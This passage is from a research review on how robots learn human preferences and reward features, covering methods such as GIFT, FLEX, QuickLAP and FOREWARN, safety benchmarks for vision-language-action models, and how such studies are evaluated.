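*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses the level of generality. In its example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. Later the robot finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a scrubber on the table. The scrubber looks like a paintbrush and the word "toothbrush" resembles "paintbrush", but only the clay belongs in the bag.

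GIFT gives GPT-4o pairs of paths, one that the person prefers and one from a default planner, and asks what the person is trying to achieve. The answer might be "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, GPT-4o uses this intent to match each of them to an object from training, or labels it a distractor if it has no bearing on the intent. The robot then scores a new trajectory ξ′ with the reward it already has:

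R_new(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

where f replaces each new object with its match and leaves positions unchanged. Suppose the robot learned a weight of −2 on time that coffee spends above a laptop, and the inferred intent is to keep liquids away from things that water damages. In a new kitchen, f treats juice as coffee, a tablet as a laptop, and a wooden spoon as a distractor. If the juice spends 0.6 above the tablet, that costs 1.2, exactly as it would for coffee above the laptop, and passing over the spoon costs nothing.

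Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. The arm had to carry a mug, sweep paper items away from a spill, pack a backpack and put things in a drawer. The backpack and drawer tasks each had two possible intents, such as storing valuables or storing electronics. For pairs of paths, they measured how often the reward gave the higher score to the path a person would prefer. They compared GIFT with matching objects by visual similarity, by similarity of text descriptions, and by asking GPT-4o without giving it an intent.

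GIFT did best on all four tasks, beating the next best method by 20 per cent for the backpack and drawer and by 7 per cent for the mug and the spill. Of the other methods, the two based on similarity placed a paper ring close to a diamond ring and a laptop far from it, although the person wanted to store valuables. GPT-4o often misclassified relevant objects as distractors when it was not given an intent. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks on a real Franka arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing the clay and storing a phone.

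GIFT's weak point is the intent it infers. Amin and colleagues report that language models vary unpredictably in how abstract an intent they infer, and GIFT has no way to abstain when the inference is uncertain. Their prompt tells GPT-4o to describe categories rather than name particular objects. This encourages generalisation, but it makes the method a poor fit for someone who wants to protect one particular laptop and doesn't care about the old phone beside it. The experiments also gave GPT-4o the names of all the objects, so they didn't test what happens when a camera misidentifies one.

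The paper proves a bound on the error that matching can introduce, but the bound compares the matched score with the score the old reward would have given the new scene. The method is needed because the old reward is unreliable with new objects, so staying close to that reward doesn't guarantee that the robot does what the person wants.

### Adding, generalising and masking

Lee and colleagues' own method, FLEX, starts from what the person says and can repair all three kinds of error. Suppose the robot is carrying a full cup of coffee across a table with a laptop and a wooden bowl on it. Its features are the cup's tilt and the cup's distance from the bowl. The distance feature is left over from an earlier misunderstanding. The user types, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

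In the add step, which comes first, GPT-4o receives the scene, the original instruction, every earlier correction, the new correction, and the current feature list. It then either proposes one new feature or replies that none is needed. Here it proposes distance from the laptop and writes the code for it.

The generalise step first prompts GPT-4o for the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, which might be that the user wants to protect electronic devices from liquid. GPT-4o then checks each feature and, if the purpose is relevant to it, can rename it after a property of the object. Distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronics, and the new code looks up every object with the property "electronic". If the robot had separate features for a laptop and a phone, both would get this name.

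In the mask step, GPT-4o labels features one at a time, giving a 1 if the robot needs the feature to compute the reward and a 0 if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues got less consistent answers when they asked about the whole list at once. The bowl gets a 0, and tilt and distance from electronics each get a 1. The robot then fits weights to the features labeled 1.

The robot has to add a laptop feature before it can generalise that feature to electronics. Masking comes last because the user's sentence mentions only the laptop. If the robot already had a phone feature and masked first, it might discard that feature as irrelevant. Generalising first lets it treat the phone as one of the electronics that the user wants to protect.

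FLEX assumes that a correction identifies which features matter but not how much. In probabilistic terms, the words are independent of the reward weights. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations, which also show whether the person wants the robot near something or far from it. "Go near the bowl" and "Keep away from the bowl" therefore require the same new feature. This simplifies the language model's task because it never has to turn a phrase into a number.

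Lee and colleagues' prompts specify a feature that averages over all matching objects, so distant objects could weaken the penalty for passing over a nearby one. Suppose a laptop is the only object on the table, and a path over it raises the electronics feature by 0.4. If the feature has a weight of −2, that path has a penalty of 0.8, so the robot takes a detour whose extra length has a penalty of 0.3. If someone then leaves a phone and a calculator at the far end of the table, the average falls to 0.13 and the penalty for crossing the laptop falls to 0.27, so the robot goes straight over it. Adding the objects' penalties instead of averaging them would avoid this.

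### Seven combinations of errors

Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX in simple two-dimensional worlds, with one scenario for each combination of the three errors. In the kitchen version, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with three alternatives: ALGAE, which only adds features; a method that lists every feature it can and then only masks features; and a single prompt for a new feature list, without separate steps.

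| Edits needed | Starting features (distance to) | FLEX | Masking alone | Unstructured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | goal | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | goal, stove | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | goal, stove, fridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add, generalise | goal, fridge | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add, mask | goal, fridge | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise, mask | goal, stove, fridge | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
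| All three | goal, fridge | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

ALGAE did well when a missing feature was the only problem but scored 0.69 when all three errors were present. The unstructured prompt used the same language model as FLEX and could in principle have made any edit. Its scores were uneven, and lowest in the scenario that needed only one new feature, which suggests that FLEX's separate steps help.

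Three of these scenarios have the same starting features and the same correction but need different edits. The robot should sometimes avoid only the stove and sometimes every heat source. The correction doesn't specify how far to generalise, so GPT-4o has to infer that from the scene and from what people usually want.

In 105 separate trials of each step, adding was wrong 8.6 per cent of the time, generalising 5.7 per cent and masking 3.8 per cent. If these errors were independent, about 17 per cent of corrections would involve at least one wrong edit. FLEX's rewards were much better than that figure might suggest, perhaps because some wrong edits are harmless. A surplus feature does little damage if the demonstrations give it a weight near zero. Wrongly masking a feature is more serious because FLEX uses a hard mask, and hard masks performed poorly in Hwang and colleagues' experiments when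 a language model made errors.

### Five corrections in a row

A robot in a home would receive many corrections over time, and each would change features that earlier ones had shaped. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues built sequences of five corrections for a simulated Franka arm. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near things that burn, or a bowling ball near fragile objects.

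In the coffee sequence, the user first sees only a bowl and mistakenly says, "Go near the bowl." A laptop then appears, and the user asks the robot not to spill on it. Next the bowl overlaps the laptop, so the robot moves towards the laptop when it should avoid it, and the user tells it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lies partly over the laptop. The robot avoids both and the user is satisfied, although the robot's feature may cover only the laptop. In the last scene the laptop is gone, and a robot with such a narrow feature carries the coffee over the phone.

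FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept scoring well on both earlier and later scenes. The user doesn't mention the phone until the end, so FLEX probably generalised from the laptop straight away. The alternatives needed more corrections and then got worse as they picked up irrelevant features.

Early generalisation helped here because the simulated user wanted to protect all electronics. A user who cared only about the laptop would have had to correct the robot for also avoiding other electronics. The sequence also couldn't reveal the averaging problem, because the laptop and phone either overlapped or appeared separately.

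### Twelve people typing corrections

Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience with robots, then used FLEX, ALGAE and masking alone, with a different task for each method. At each of the five stages, they watched the robot's current path and the path it should have taken, and typed a correction. The robot updated its reward before the next stage.

Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they meant (p = 0.006) and leaving other parts of the task alone (p = 0.047). They rated it significantly higher than masking alone only for understanding what they meant (p = 0.031). Ratings did not differ significantly for ease of use or for how collaborative the robot seemed.

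The comparison with ALGAE may not be quite fair. Lee and colleagues say they used ALGAE's original prompts exactly, which have no place for a person's words. If the prompts in the study also had no place for them, participants were typing corrections that ALGAE couldn't use, which would help explain why they felt misunderstood. Masking alone is the more informative comparison, and FLEX's advantage over it was smaller.

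Participants saw the robot only in simulation because some of the competing methods made the arm move erratically. Lee and colleagues later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real Franka arm, and FLEX had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. This shows that the method can handle the way people actually write, but it leaves open how they would correct a real arm holding hot coffee, when they might have less time to type and more reason to worry.

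### Personal preferences and features without names

The researchers also assigned preferences to the people teaching the robot. Everyone given the coffee task had to teach it to protect electronics, a preference GPT-4o could easily guess. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that FLEX handles widely held preferences well but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones.

The way FLEX generalises makes this worse, because it can use only the properties listed for objects in the scene. The bowl is listed as "wooden", "lightweight", "round" and "dishware". Someone who says "Careful with that bowl" because it belonged to their grandmother wants the robot to be careful with other inherited things too, but none of those properties identifies inherited things. In the laptop example, the simulator had already listed the relevant property, "electronic".

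Even for a common preference, the right level of generality can be debatable. In Lee and colleagues' coffee task, the robot had to protect electronics, while in Amin and colleagues' mug task, it had to keep liquids away from anything sensitive to water. A passport belongs only to the second category. Answering "Do you mean all electronics, or anything that could get wet?" would take the user a few seconds, but neither method has the robot ask.

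Some features are hard to put into words. Lee and colleagues restricted FLEX to rigid objects and slow movements, and they expect that cloth, rope or fast motion may need other kinds of input. Li and colleagues' benchmark may not test for this difficulty, since it is limited to preferences that people can express in language. It is sometimes easier to show a difference than to describe it, and in Ngui and colleagues' virtual scenes a person can also do that by swapping a full cup for an empty one. They also taught models to avoid a laptop only when the robot carried an open cup, by adding examples in which the cup was closed and the person had no preference. Here too, someone had to list in advance which cups were open.

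### When a correction says how much

People often say how much a feature should matter. If the robot already avoids the laptop and the user says, "Stay even further away", the robot has the right features but gives distance from the laptop too little weight. FLEX ignores this information. Other researchers have built methods around such sentences. For example, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) uses phrases such as "Move farther from the cube" and "Move slower".

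The most useful part of a correction can be how much it tells the robot to change. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used single sentences such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" to adjust a pretrained robot's movements directly. After they moved a real arm's base, one sentence per group of ten trials raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 out of 30 to 30 out of 30. GPT-5 mini watched the simulated failures and wrote the same kind of correction, but it fixed none of them, which suggests that the person's sense of size and timing made the corrections effective. However, the sentences didn't change the robot's features or its policy, so each new task needed a new sentence.

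Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use words to change the weights. The person pushes the robot and speaks at the same time. One language model query picks out the relevant features, and another suggests how far to shift each weight, μ, and how confident to be. For each feature, the robot then computes

θ_new = θ + (σ² · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

where ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the push. The variance σ² is small when the language model is confident, and Λ is large for features that the sentence doesn't concern, which holds their weights nearly still.

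Suppose the weight on closeness to the laptop is −1, Λ is 1, the push reduces closeness by 0.2, and the language model translates "even further" into a shift of −0.5 in that weight. If the model's confidence is high (σ² = 0.25), the new weight is −1.44, and most of the change comes from the words. If its confidence is low (σ² = 4), the new weight is −1.26, and most of the change comes from the push.

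In a driving simulator, 15 non-experts taught a car by steering and speaking. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than a method that used only the steering (p = 0.040) and a version of itself that updated the weights from the words alone (p = 0.015). Participants often gave instructions like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features. One said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, and QuickLAP avoided learning the wrong preference by balancing the two signals.

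QuickLAP needs a fixed list of features, so it can't respond to "Not over my phone!" if the robot has no feature that covers phones. FLEX could supply that feature, and QuickLAP could then adjust the feature's weight. A combined system would have to decide whether a correction calls for a new feature or a different weight. A person might say "Stay away from the phone" because the robot has no phone feature or because it gives that feature too little weight, and the robot can check its feature list to find out which.

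## Whether large pretrained robot models make this step unnecessary

A vision-language-action model uses one network to turn camera images and words, such as its owner's "Not over my phone!", into movements. It has no feature list to correct. If the network already keeps mugs away from phones, nobody has to teach it features.

Such a network also avoids the risk of a feature list or a hard mask leaving the laptop out of the input. Pretraining weakens the usual objection that learning from raw images takes too much data, because most of the data needn't come from robots. Web text describes what coffee does to electronics, and videos filmed at home show people mostly handling their belongings the way they want them handled.

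Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares robotics to language modelling, where GPT-3 could translate and answer trivia questions without training for either task. Lee dates the equivalent moment in robotics to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large language model trained to output robot actions. On this view, pretrained models will replace hand-built features in robotics, as they replaced hand-built grammar rules in language processing.

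But the precedent also supports the view that this step is still necessary. Lee notes that OpenAI needed two more years after GPT-3 to develop the techniques that turned the raw model into a usable chatbot. The model had gained its abilities from scale, but it took a further step to make it behave as users wanted.

### From images and words to movements

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about five billion parameters, built by the company Physical Intelligence. A vision encoder compresses current and recent camera images, and a pretrained vision-language model processes them together with a prompt. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the vision-language model's internal activations to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step towards a plausible sequence.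 The robot often carries out only part of the chunk before the model computes the next one.

Training approximately maximises

average of log π(a | o, C)

where a is the recorded chunk of actions, o is the recent observations, including the robot's joint positions, and C is the prompt. Nothing in this objective refers to laptops or preferences. They affect training only if they show up in the recorded movements or the prompt.

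The prompt for earlier models in the series was a short task description. Ai and colleagues add a description of the next step, generated images of how the scene should soon look, and information about each training recording. This information includes the recording's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. Human annotators supply the scores and label the mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt can then specify speed, high quality and no mistakes.

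This lets preferences influence the robot in several ways. A user could describe a detour in words, and a generated image could show the mug well clear of the laptop. The quality score already brings human judgement into training. However, a single score combines everything the annotator noticed, and an annotator who doesn't know the laptop's owner might give a 5 to a quick, tidy delivery that carries the mug over the keyboard.

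Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that produces movements and a reasoning model that communicates with people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks progress. The reasoning model can also stop the robot if somebody comes too close. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor in November with improved dexterity, reliability and safety.

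Many users will adapt such models to their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets developers upload data and fine-tune the company's latest models. Those data then have to capture people's preferences as well as the task. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on ordinary demonstrations followed requests about how to do a task only slightly more often than chance.

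### What success scores leave out

*LangForce* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on images alone. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that received instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the model could usually infer the task from the image. A model that has learned the usual behaviour for a familiar scene could therefore score well while ignoring an instruction such as "keep it away from the laptop".

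*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 24 policies behaved on the way to the goal. It added eight kinds of safety rule to the tasks of two existing simulated benchmarks. An attempt counts as unsafe if, for example, the robot tilts a held object more than 15 degrees in transport, moves a bystander object more than 5 millimetres, or presses on something with more than 200 newtons. A rule doesn't apply where the task requires breaking it, as when the robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack. These rules are crude versions of preferences that nearly everybody shares.

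On the tabletop benchmark, fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90 per cent of attempts, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their attempts were unsafe. On the kitchen benchmark, between 38 and 56 per cent of each policy's successes broke a rule. Among five policies tested on the same kitchen scenes, success ranged from 43.1 to 81.9 per cent, while the share of safe attempts stayed between 48.9 and 52.0 per cent. The most successful, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, was trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot data. The five differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of scale, but the result is evidence against the idea that more data automatically makes robots careful.

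Other evidence is more favorable to the stronger models. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), 12.5 per cent of successes were unsafe for the best of four policies, compared with 37.5 per cent for a weaker one. Some of the gap in Fan and colleagues' results may also come from the tasks. On four of 58 tasks, even the policy with the fewest violations broke a rule in more than half of its successes, so those tasks, as set up, may require rough contact. Still, *OopsieVerse* (2026), which simulates damage directly, also found that a model with high task success often damaged things along the way.

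### When the same movement becomes harmful

Unlike limits on tilt and force, some constraints depend on what the objects are. For *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement, such as putting a power bank on a tray and putting it on a stove. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on the safe tasks only. As the models got better at those, they also got better at carrying out the harmful versions.

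In simulation, the model π0 completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the harmful ones. It reached a point where harm was imminent in 61 per cent of the harmful cases, so some of its failures to complete harmful tasks were due to poor execution rather than avoidance of harm. On a real Franka arm, with 100 trials per instruction, it completed 46.0 per cent of the safe tasks and 39.6 per cent of the harmful ones. The harmful tasks included handing a hazardous object to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin.

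The researchers then mixed in an equal number of examples in which the robot begins to respond to a harmful instruction but returns to its rest position. Completion of harmful tasks on the real arm fell to 0.4 per cent, and performance on safe tasks did not decline. This favors the end-to-end approach, since new data fixed the problem without any feature list. But somebody had to know which contrasts to include. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs whose safe and harmful versions looked or sounded alike.

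Chen and colleagues suggest that the pretrained network may contain knowledge of these hazards and that training on actions suppresses or bypasses it. As evidence, they cite a separate vision-language model, which they used as a judge to stop the robot before it did harm. The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the property hazards, which involve damage to or loss of people's belongings, such as the laptop. Because the judge was a different model, its results don't establish what knowledge the robots' own networks contained.

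General-purpose language models can also control or supervise robots. *ARC* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind study, ASIMOV-2.0, in which every leading model of 2025 broke at least 30 per cent of the constraints when it had to account for the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models do well on at least some blatant cases. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), four of six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

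Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from the one needed in the mug example, where the laptop's owner makes a harmless request and expects the robot to carry it out in a particular way.

### Personal preferences are mostly untested

Tests of that second skill are scarcer, and most state the preference or don't test a robot's movements. Li and colleagues' benchmark, discussed earlier, states the preference in words, and vision-language-action models still struggled with it. Gao, Hadfield-Menell and Ma (2026), in *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models*, point out that existing benchmarks focus on generally held preferences. Their dataset supplies a user's preferences in the prompt, but it tests vision-language models and doesn't involve robot control. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) comes closer, because models have to infer an unstated preference from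 a record of someone's behaviour and then plan accordingly. It evaluates those predictions and plans, but doesn't test whether a robot's movements would respect the preference.

*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) addresses the related problem of getting a robot to handle a particular user's objects. But identifying a user's cup is not enough to determine how the user wants it carried.

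None of these studies compares a vision-language-action model with a robot that has learned explicit features, on the same tasks and with the same amount of human effort. The feature-based methods beat networks trained on small amounts of data, which is weak evidence that they would beat a model pretrained on the web. The tests of pretrained models show that they often violate constraints, but do not show whether a robot with taught features would violate fewer. A fair comparison would give both systems the same few minutes of a person's time and report task success and adherence to the person's preferences separately.

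### Fine-tuning on preferences

Even if pretraining doesn't instil the right preferences, developers could add them afterwards. Direct preference optimisation does this with pairs of behaviours. Leaving out a scaling constant, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( log[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − log[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)] )

Here a⁺ is the preferred behaviour, a⁻ is the other one, π₀ is the original policy, π is the policy being trained, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At the start the two policies are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of carrying the mug level and halves the probability of carrying it tilted, the loss falls to 0.22.

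Fan and colleagues adapted this to flow matching and applied it to a model called π0.5. They recorded 1,600 attempts at a set of tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs, each containing a safe success and an unsafe success from the same starting position. Because both attempts succeeded, a success score could not have told them apart. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. In the best run, 94.5 per cent of attempts were safe.

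The test used new starting positions but the same tasks, so it doesn't show whether the model would be more careful in a different kitchen. The labels also came from the benchmark's rules rather than from people's judgments, and those rules are effectively a hand-written list of tilts, forces and displacements. The trained policy runs without the list, but the researchers needed it to decide which behaviour to reward. RAPL, described earlier, gets its labels from a representation learned from people's rankings, but it also needs that representation before it can label anything.

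### Choosing among a policy's proposals

FOREWARN, the method in *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian et al., 2025), steers the policy while it runs, without changing it. It samples 100 action plans and groups them into six distinct options. A world model, a network trained to predict what follows from an action, then predicts the outcome of each option. A fine-tuned vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle". It then compares the descriptions with the user's request and picks an option.

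The world model and the descriptions both matter. FOREWARN's descriptions were right 82 per cent of the time across two tasks, compared with 37 per cent for a vision-language model fine-tuned to describe outcomes directly from the planned actions.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm that picked up a cup, picked up a bag of chips, or moved a fork to a bowl. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the task the way the user preferred. Some preferences were implicit. For instance, the request to serve a guest a cup of water didn't mention keeping the gripper out of the water. The researchers then changed the requests so that a different behaviour became the right one. For example, they might add that the cup's handle was covered in oil, which made the rim the better place to hold it.

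| Share of 20 trials that succeeded | Cup | Bag | Fork | Cup, new request | Bag, new request | Fork, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Classifier without words | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The classifier predicted success directly from the world model's output. It matched FOREWARN on familiar requests but did much worse on new ones, because it had learned which outcomes counted as good and could not change that when the request changed. FOREWARN's descriptions, in effect, represented the task in words. Like other explicit representations, they can leave out details that matter. For example, an outcome described only as "grasps the cup by the handle" omits the laptop under the arm's path.

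The success measure combines completion with preference, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. The policy was also a small one trained on 100 demonstrations per task, not a vision-language-action model. The same procedure could work with a larger model, provided its proposals include the behaviour the user wants. If one plan in 100 goes round the laptop, 100 samples have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, but the chance falls to about 10 per cent if one plan in 1,000 does.

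*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) builds on this framework with a robot that can also ask for help or learn when it is uncertain. Another approach pushes the network's internal activations in a direction associated with the desired behaviour while the network runs. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) notes several recent attempts to do this with vision-language-action models and cites work that found limits to how reliably such directions generalise.

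### Would the representations align on their own?

Another argument for leaving representations alone is that they may align with people's on their own. Some researchers think that large models converge on similar representations as they improve because they all model the same world, an idea often called the Platonic representation hypothesis. People model that world too, so the best robot models might represent a kitchen much as people do.

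Evidence is mixed on whether pretrained models represent things as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite early work in which neural networks' representations of images correlated with people's similarity judgements. They also cite later studies in which better object-recognition models often matched human judgements less well, and leading language models lacked key aspects of human representations. These studies are from 2023 or earlier, so they can't settle the question for current models, but they do show that better performance doesn't necessarily bring a closer match to people.

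Convergence also wouldn't be enough to show that this step is unnecessary. A network can encode the distance between mug and laptop so that a linear map could recover it, and its action expert can still fail to use it. If Chen and colleagues' explanation for the harmful tasks is correct, those tasks are an example. The robot also can't learn which of two housemates minds a mug near the laptop just from a representation that all large models share.

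Sucholutsky and Griffiths's result on learning from a few examples, described earlier, complicates things further because partly aligned models did worse than models with either high or low alignment.

Information theory offers one way to see how strong disagreement could help. Suppose a robot and a person each answer questions about which of two situations is more like a third, and both answers are equally common. If they agree with probability p, the robot's answer provides

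1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the person's. This is 0.53 bits when they agree 90 per cent of the time and zero when they agree half the time. At 10 per cent it is 0.53 again, because one can simply reverse the robot's answers.

A pretrained robot model is unlikely to represent tasks in the opposite way from its user, so it probably won't get the advantage found at the low-alignment end of the U. The more realistic concern is that it will fall in the middle. A model that has learned some of what people care about might be harder to teach with a few corrections than a less aligned one, and a modest improvement in alignment might not help. The study didn't involve robots, but it casts doubt on the assumption that partial alignment from pretraining gives a robot a head start in learning the rest.

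### Large policies with small human-taught parts

A robot could also combine hand-taught features with a pretrained policy. The policy would propose motions, and a much smaller component taught by the user would evaluate them. In the mug example, the policy might propose both the direct path and the detour, and the detour would score higher on a reward that uses only path length and time above the laptop. The user would teach those two features and their weights, but wouldn't have to teach the robot how to hold a mug.

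A designer could build the evaluating part without listing named features, by training a small layer on the pretrained model's internal activations with people's similarity judgements or rankings. The layer might need few answers if the activations already encode what the user cares about in an accessible form. This seems to me the most promising use of pretraining here, but the FOREWARN experiments support only the general idea of judging proposals separately.

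Such a layer could also work as a monitor that stops the robot or asks the user when a proposed path looks bad. Google DeepMind's separate reasoning model has a similar role. Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether that model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain.

A small layer brings back the problem of missing features, but in a more limited form. If the layer has no feature for the laptop, it will rank the direct path first, while the policy may still favour the detour because of its training. A designer then has to decide how far the layer may overrule the policy. Choosing a plan can also take too long. FOREWARN took 3.7 seconds, which is acceptable before the arm moves but too slow when someone slides a laptop under a mug the arm is already carrying.

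## Human judgement as the standard of evaluation

Someone has to judge how well a robot carried the mug, whether its features came from its user or from pretraining. Bobu and colleagues call humans "the ultimate evaluator of robot performance", and their case for matching representations rests on this premise. That premise could mean any of three things, and a robot can meet one of these standards while failing another: that people's approval defines success, that people's judgement is the best available evidence of success, or that a person's own representation is the right target for the robot.

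Suppose the robot drips coffee under the laptop's keyboard, where the owner can't see it, and the owner thanks it. If approval defines success, the delivery went well, at least until the laptop stops working. If approval is only evidence of success, the owner was mistaken. Suppose another robot keeps all liquids half a metre away from anything with a battery. Its owner likes every delivery but has never thought about batteries. This robot performs perfectly when judged by its owner's approval, although it doesn't represent the task as the owner does.

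The claim about representations therefore doesn't follow from either claim about judgement. It needs separate practical reasons, mainly that people can teach, correct and inspect a robot more easily when the features it uses to represent a task match their own. Those reasons are decent, but they justify the match as a means to good behaviour, so designers can trade it off against other means.

Bobu and colleagues' formalism allows for this gap. They write r* for the person's true preference over states of the world and r_H for the reward the person computes from their own representation, and they describe r_H as an approximation of r*. But the alignment measure ψ counts anything beyond the person's representation as surplus, even if r* depends on it, as with coffee under the keys.

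### What the usual measures can show

Studies of robot representations mostly use five kinds of measure.

| Measure | What researchers compare | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known features | The robot's representation with features the researchers chose | The representation contains those features in an accessible form |
| Agreement with held-out comparisons | The robot's predictions with answers it didn't train on | The learned reward predicts this person's answers to similar questions |
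| Reward under a preset preference | The robot's path with the best and worst paths under the researchers' reward | A person can pass a known preference to the robot |
| Questionnaires | People's impressions of different methods | People find one method easier, or feel that it understands them better |
| Head-to-head ratings | Two robots' attempts at the same task | An evaluator thinks one attempt was better overall |

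Testing whether a robot has recovered known features requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it suits simulation. Held-out comparisons need only the person's choices, so they are more useful with real people, although inconsistency in those choices limits the score. In the *SIRL* study, Bobu, Liu and colleagues held back 30 per cent of each participant's answers for testing. When they replaced the participants' answers with simulated ones, accuracy rose slightly for both *SIRL* and the random network, which they take as a sign of noise in the real answers.

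Researchers could measure this noise by asking some questions twice. Suppose a person gives the answer that fits their preference 90 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two answers to the same question will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time, and even a perfect model of their preference will predict only 90 per cent of their answers. Without the repeated questions, a reader can't tell whether a score of 90 per cent leaves room for improvement.

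For a preset preference, Lee and colleagues score FLEX by normalised reward:

score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

where R is the reward of the robot's path. In the earlier mug example, with weights of −1 on length and −2 on time above the laptop, the detour has a reward of −1.3 and the direct path −2.2. If these are the best and worst paths available, a robot that takes the detour scores 1. For a user who cares only about length, the rewards are −1.3 and −1.0, and the same robot scores 0. The score therefore applies only to people who share the researchers' weights.

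A questionnaire scale can be reliable and still measure something other than what its label suggests. Reliability means that people give similar answers when they fill it in again, and that answers to questions about the same thing go together. Peng and colleagues used a seven-point survey based on NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, to compare two ways of telling PLGA what matters. Participants rated describing a preference as less physically demanding than editing a list of features (p < 0.05), though they did both at a computer. Editing the list may have taken more typing, or people who found it irritating may have rated it worse on everything. It is impossible to tell which from the ratings.

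Ratings have also diverged from other measures. In one case, people liked information gain least, although it had been the most accurate method in simulation. This suggests using questionnaires to assess what teaching a robot is like and other measures to assess what the robot learned, though one case doesn't show how reliable any rating scale is.

### Whose preference the study tests

In many of these studies, researchers also tell participants what to want. In the *SIRL* study, Bobu, Liu and colleagues chose both the features and each person's preference, and they acknowledge having almost "engineered" participants' representation. In the FLEX study, participants corrected the robot towards an on-screen goal path that came from a preset reward.

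Researchers have good reasons to assign participants a goal. If they know the right answer, they can calculate how far the robot is from it, and if everyone has the same goal, they can average across people. But this design only tests whether the robot can recover the researchers' features from a participant's words or movements. It doesn't test whether people would care about those features at home, or would think to mention them without a goal path on the screen. It probably also makes the methods look better than they are, because researchers will tend to choose preferences their robot can represent.

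Peng and colleagues came closer to people's own preferences by testing PLGA's policies against feature lists that participants had edited. But the participants started from GPT-4's best guess, which may have influenced them, and could choose only from the simulator's objects and textures. Someone who wanted a particular plate because it came from a relative could select only "plate". The robot's score also depended on the list, so the study didn't establish whether participants would have liked what the robot did.

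Other studies described earlier also let people bring their own preferences. Participants in the calibration study had their own rules about hot stoves, but judged maps of a feature instead of a moving robot. The older adults who helped test TAACo talked about tasks in their own households, and the researchers measured how well the system predicted their choices. By contrast, Li and colleagues asked 15 people to rate whether each of 37 preferences for their benchmark was plausible in a home, and people can find a preference plausible without having it. Li and colleagues say these ratings don't replace larger or longer studies, or studies with real robots.

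A more convincing study would recruit people who already use the robot regularly, as Bobu, Liu and colleagues recommend. The researchers wouldn't name any features. After teaching the robot, each person would watch it in new situations, without knowing which method had trained it, and choose the behaviour they would want at home. Some situations would separate features that usually go together, for example by moving the laptop away from the window. The researchers would record task success separately, repeat some questions, and ask again a few weeks later. This would be slow and expensive, and would provide no true reward to score against, so preset preferences will probably remain useful for early tests.

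### Rating robots at scale

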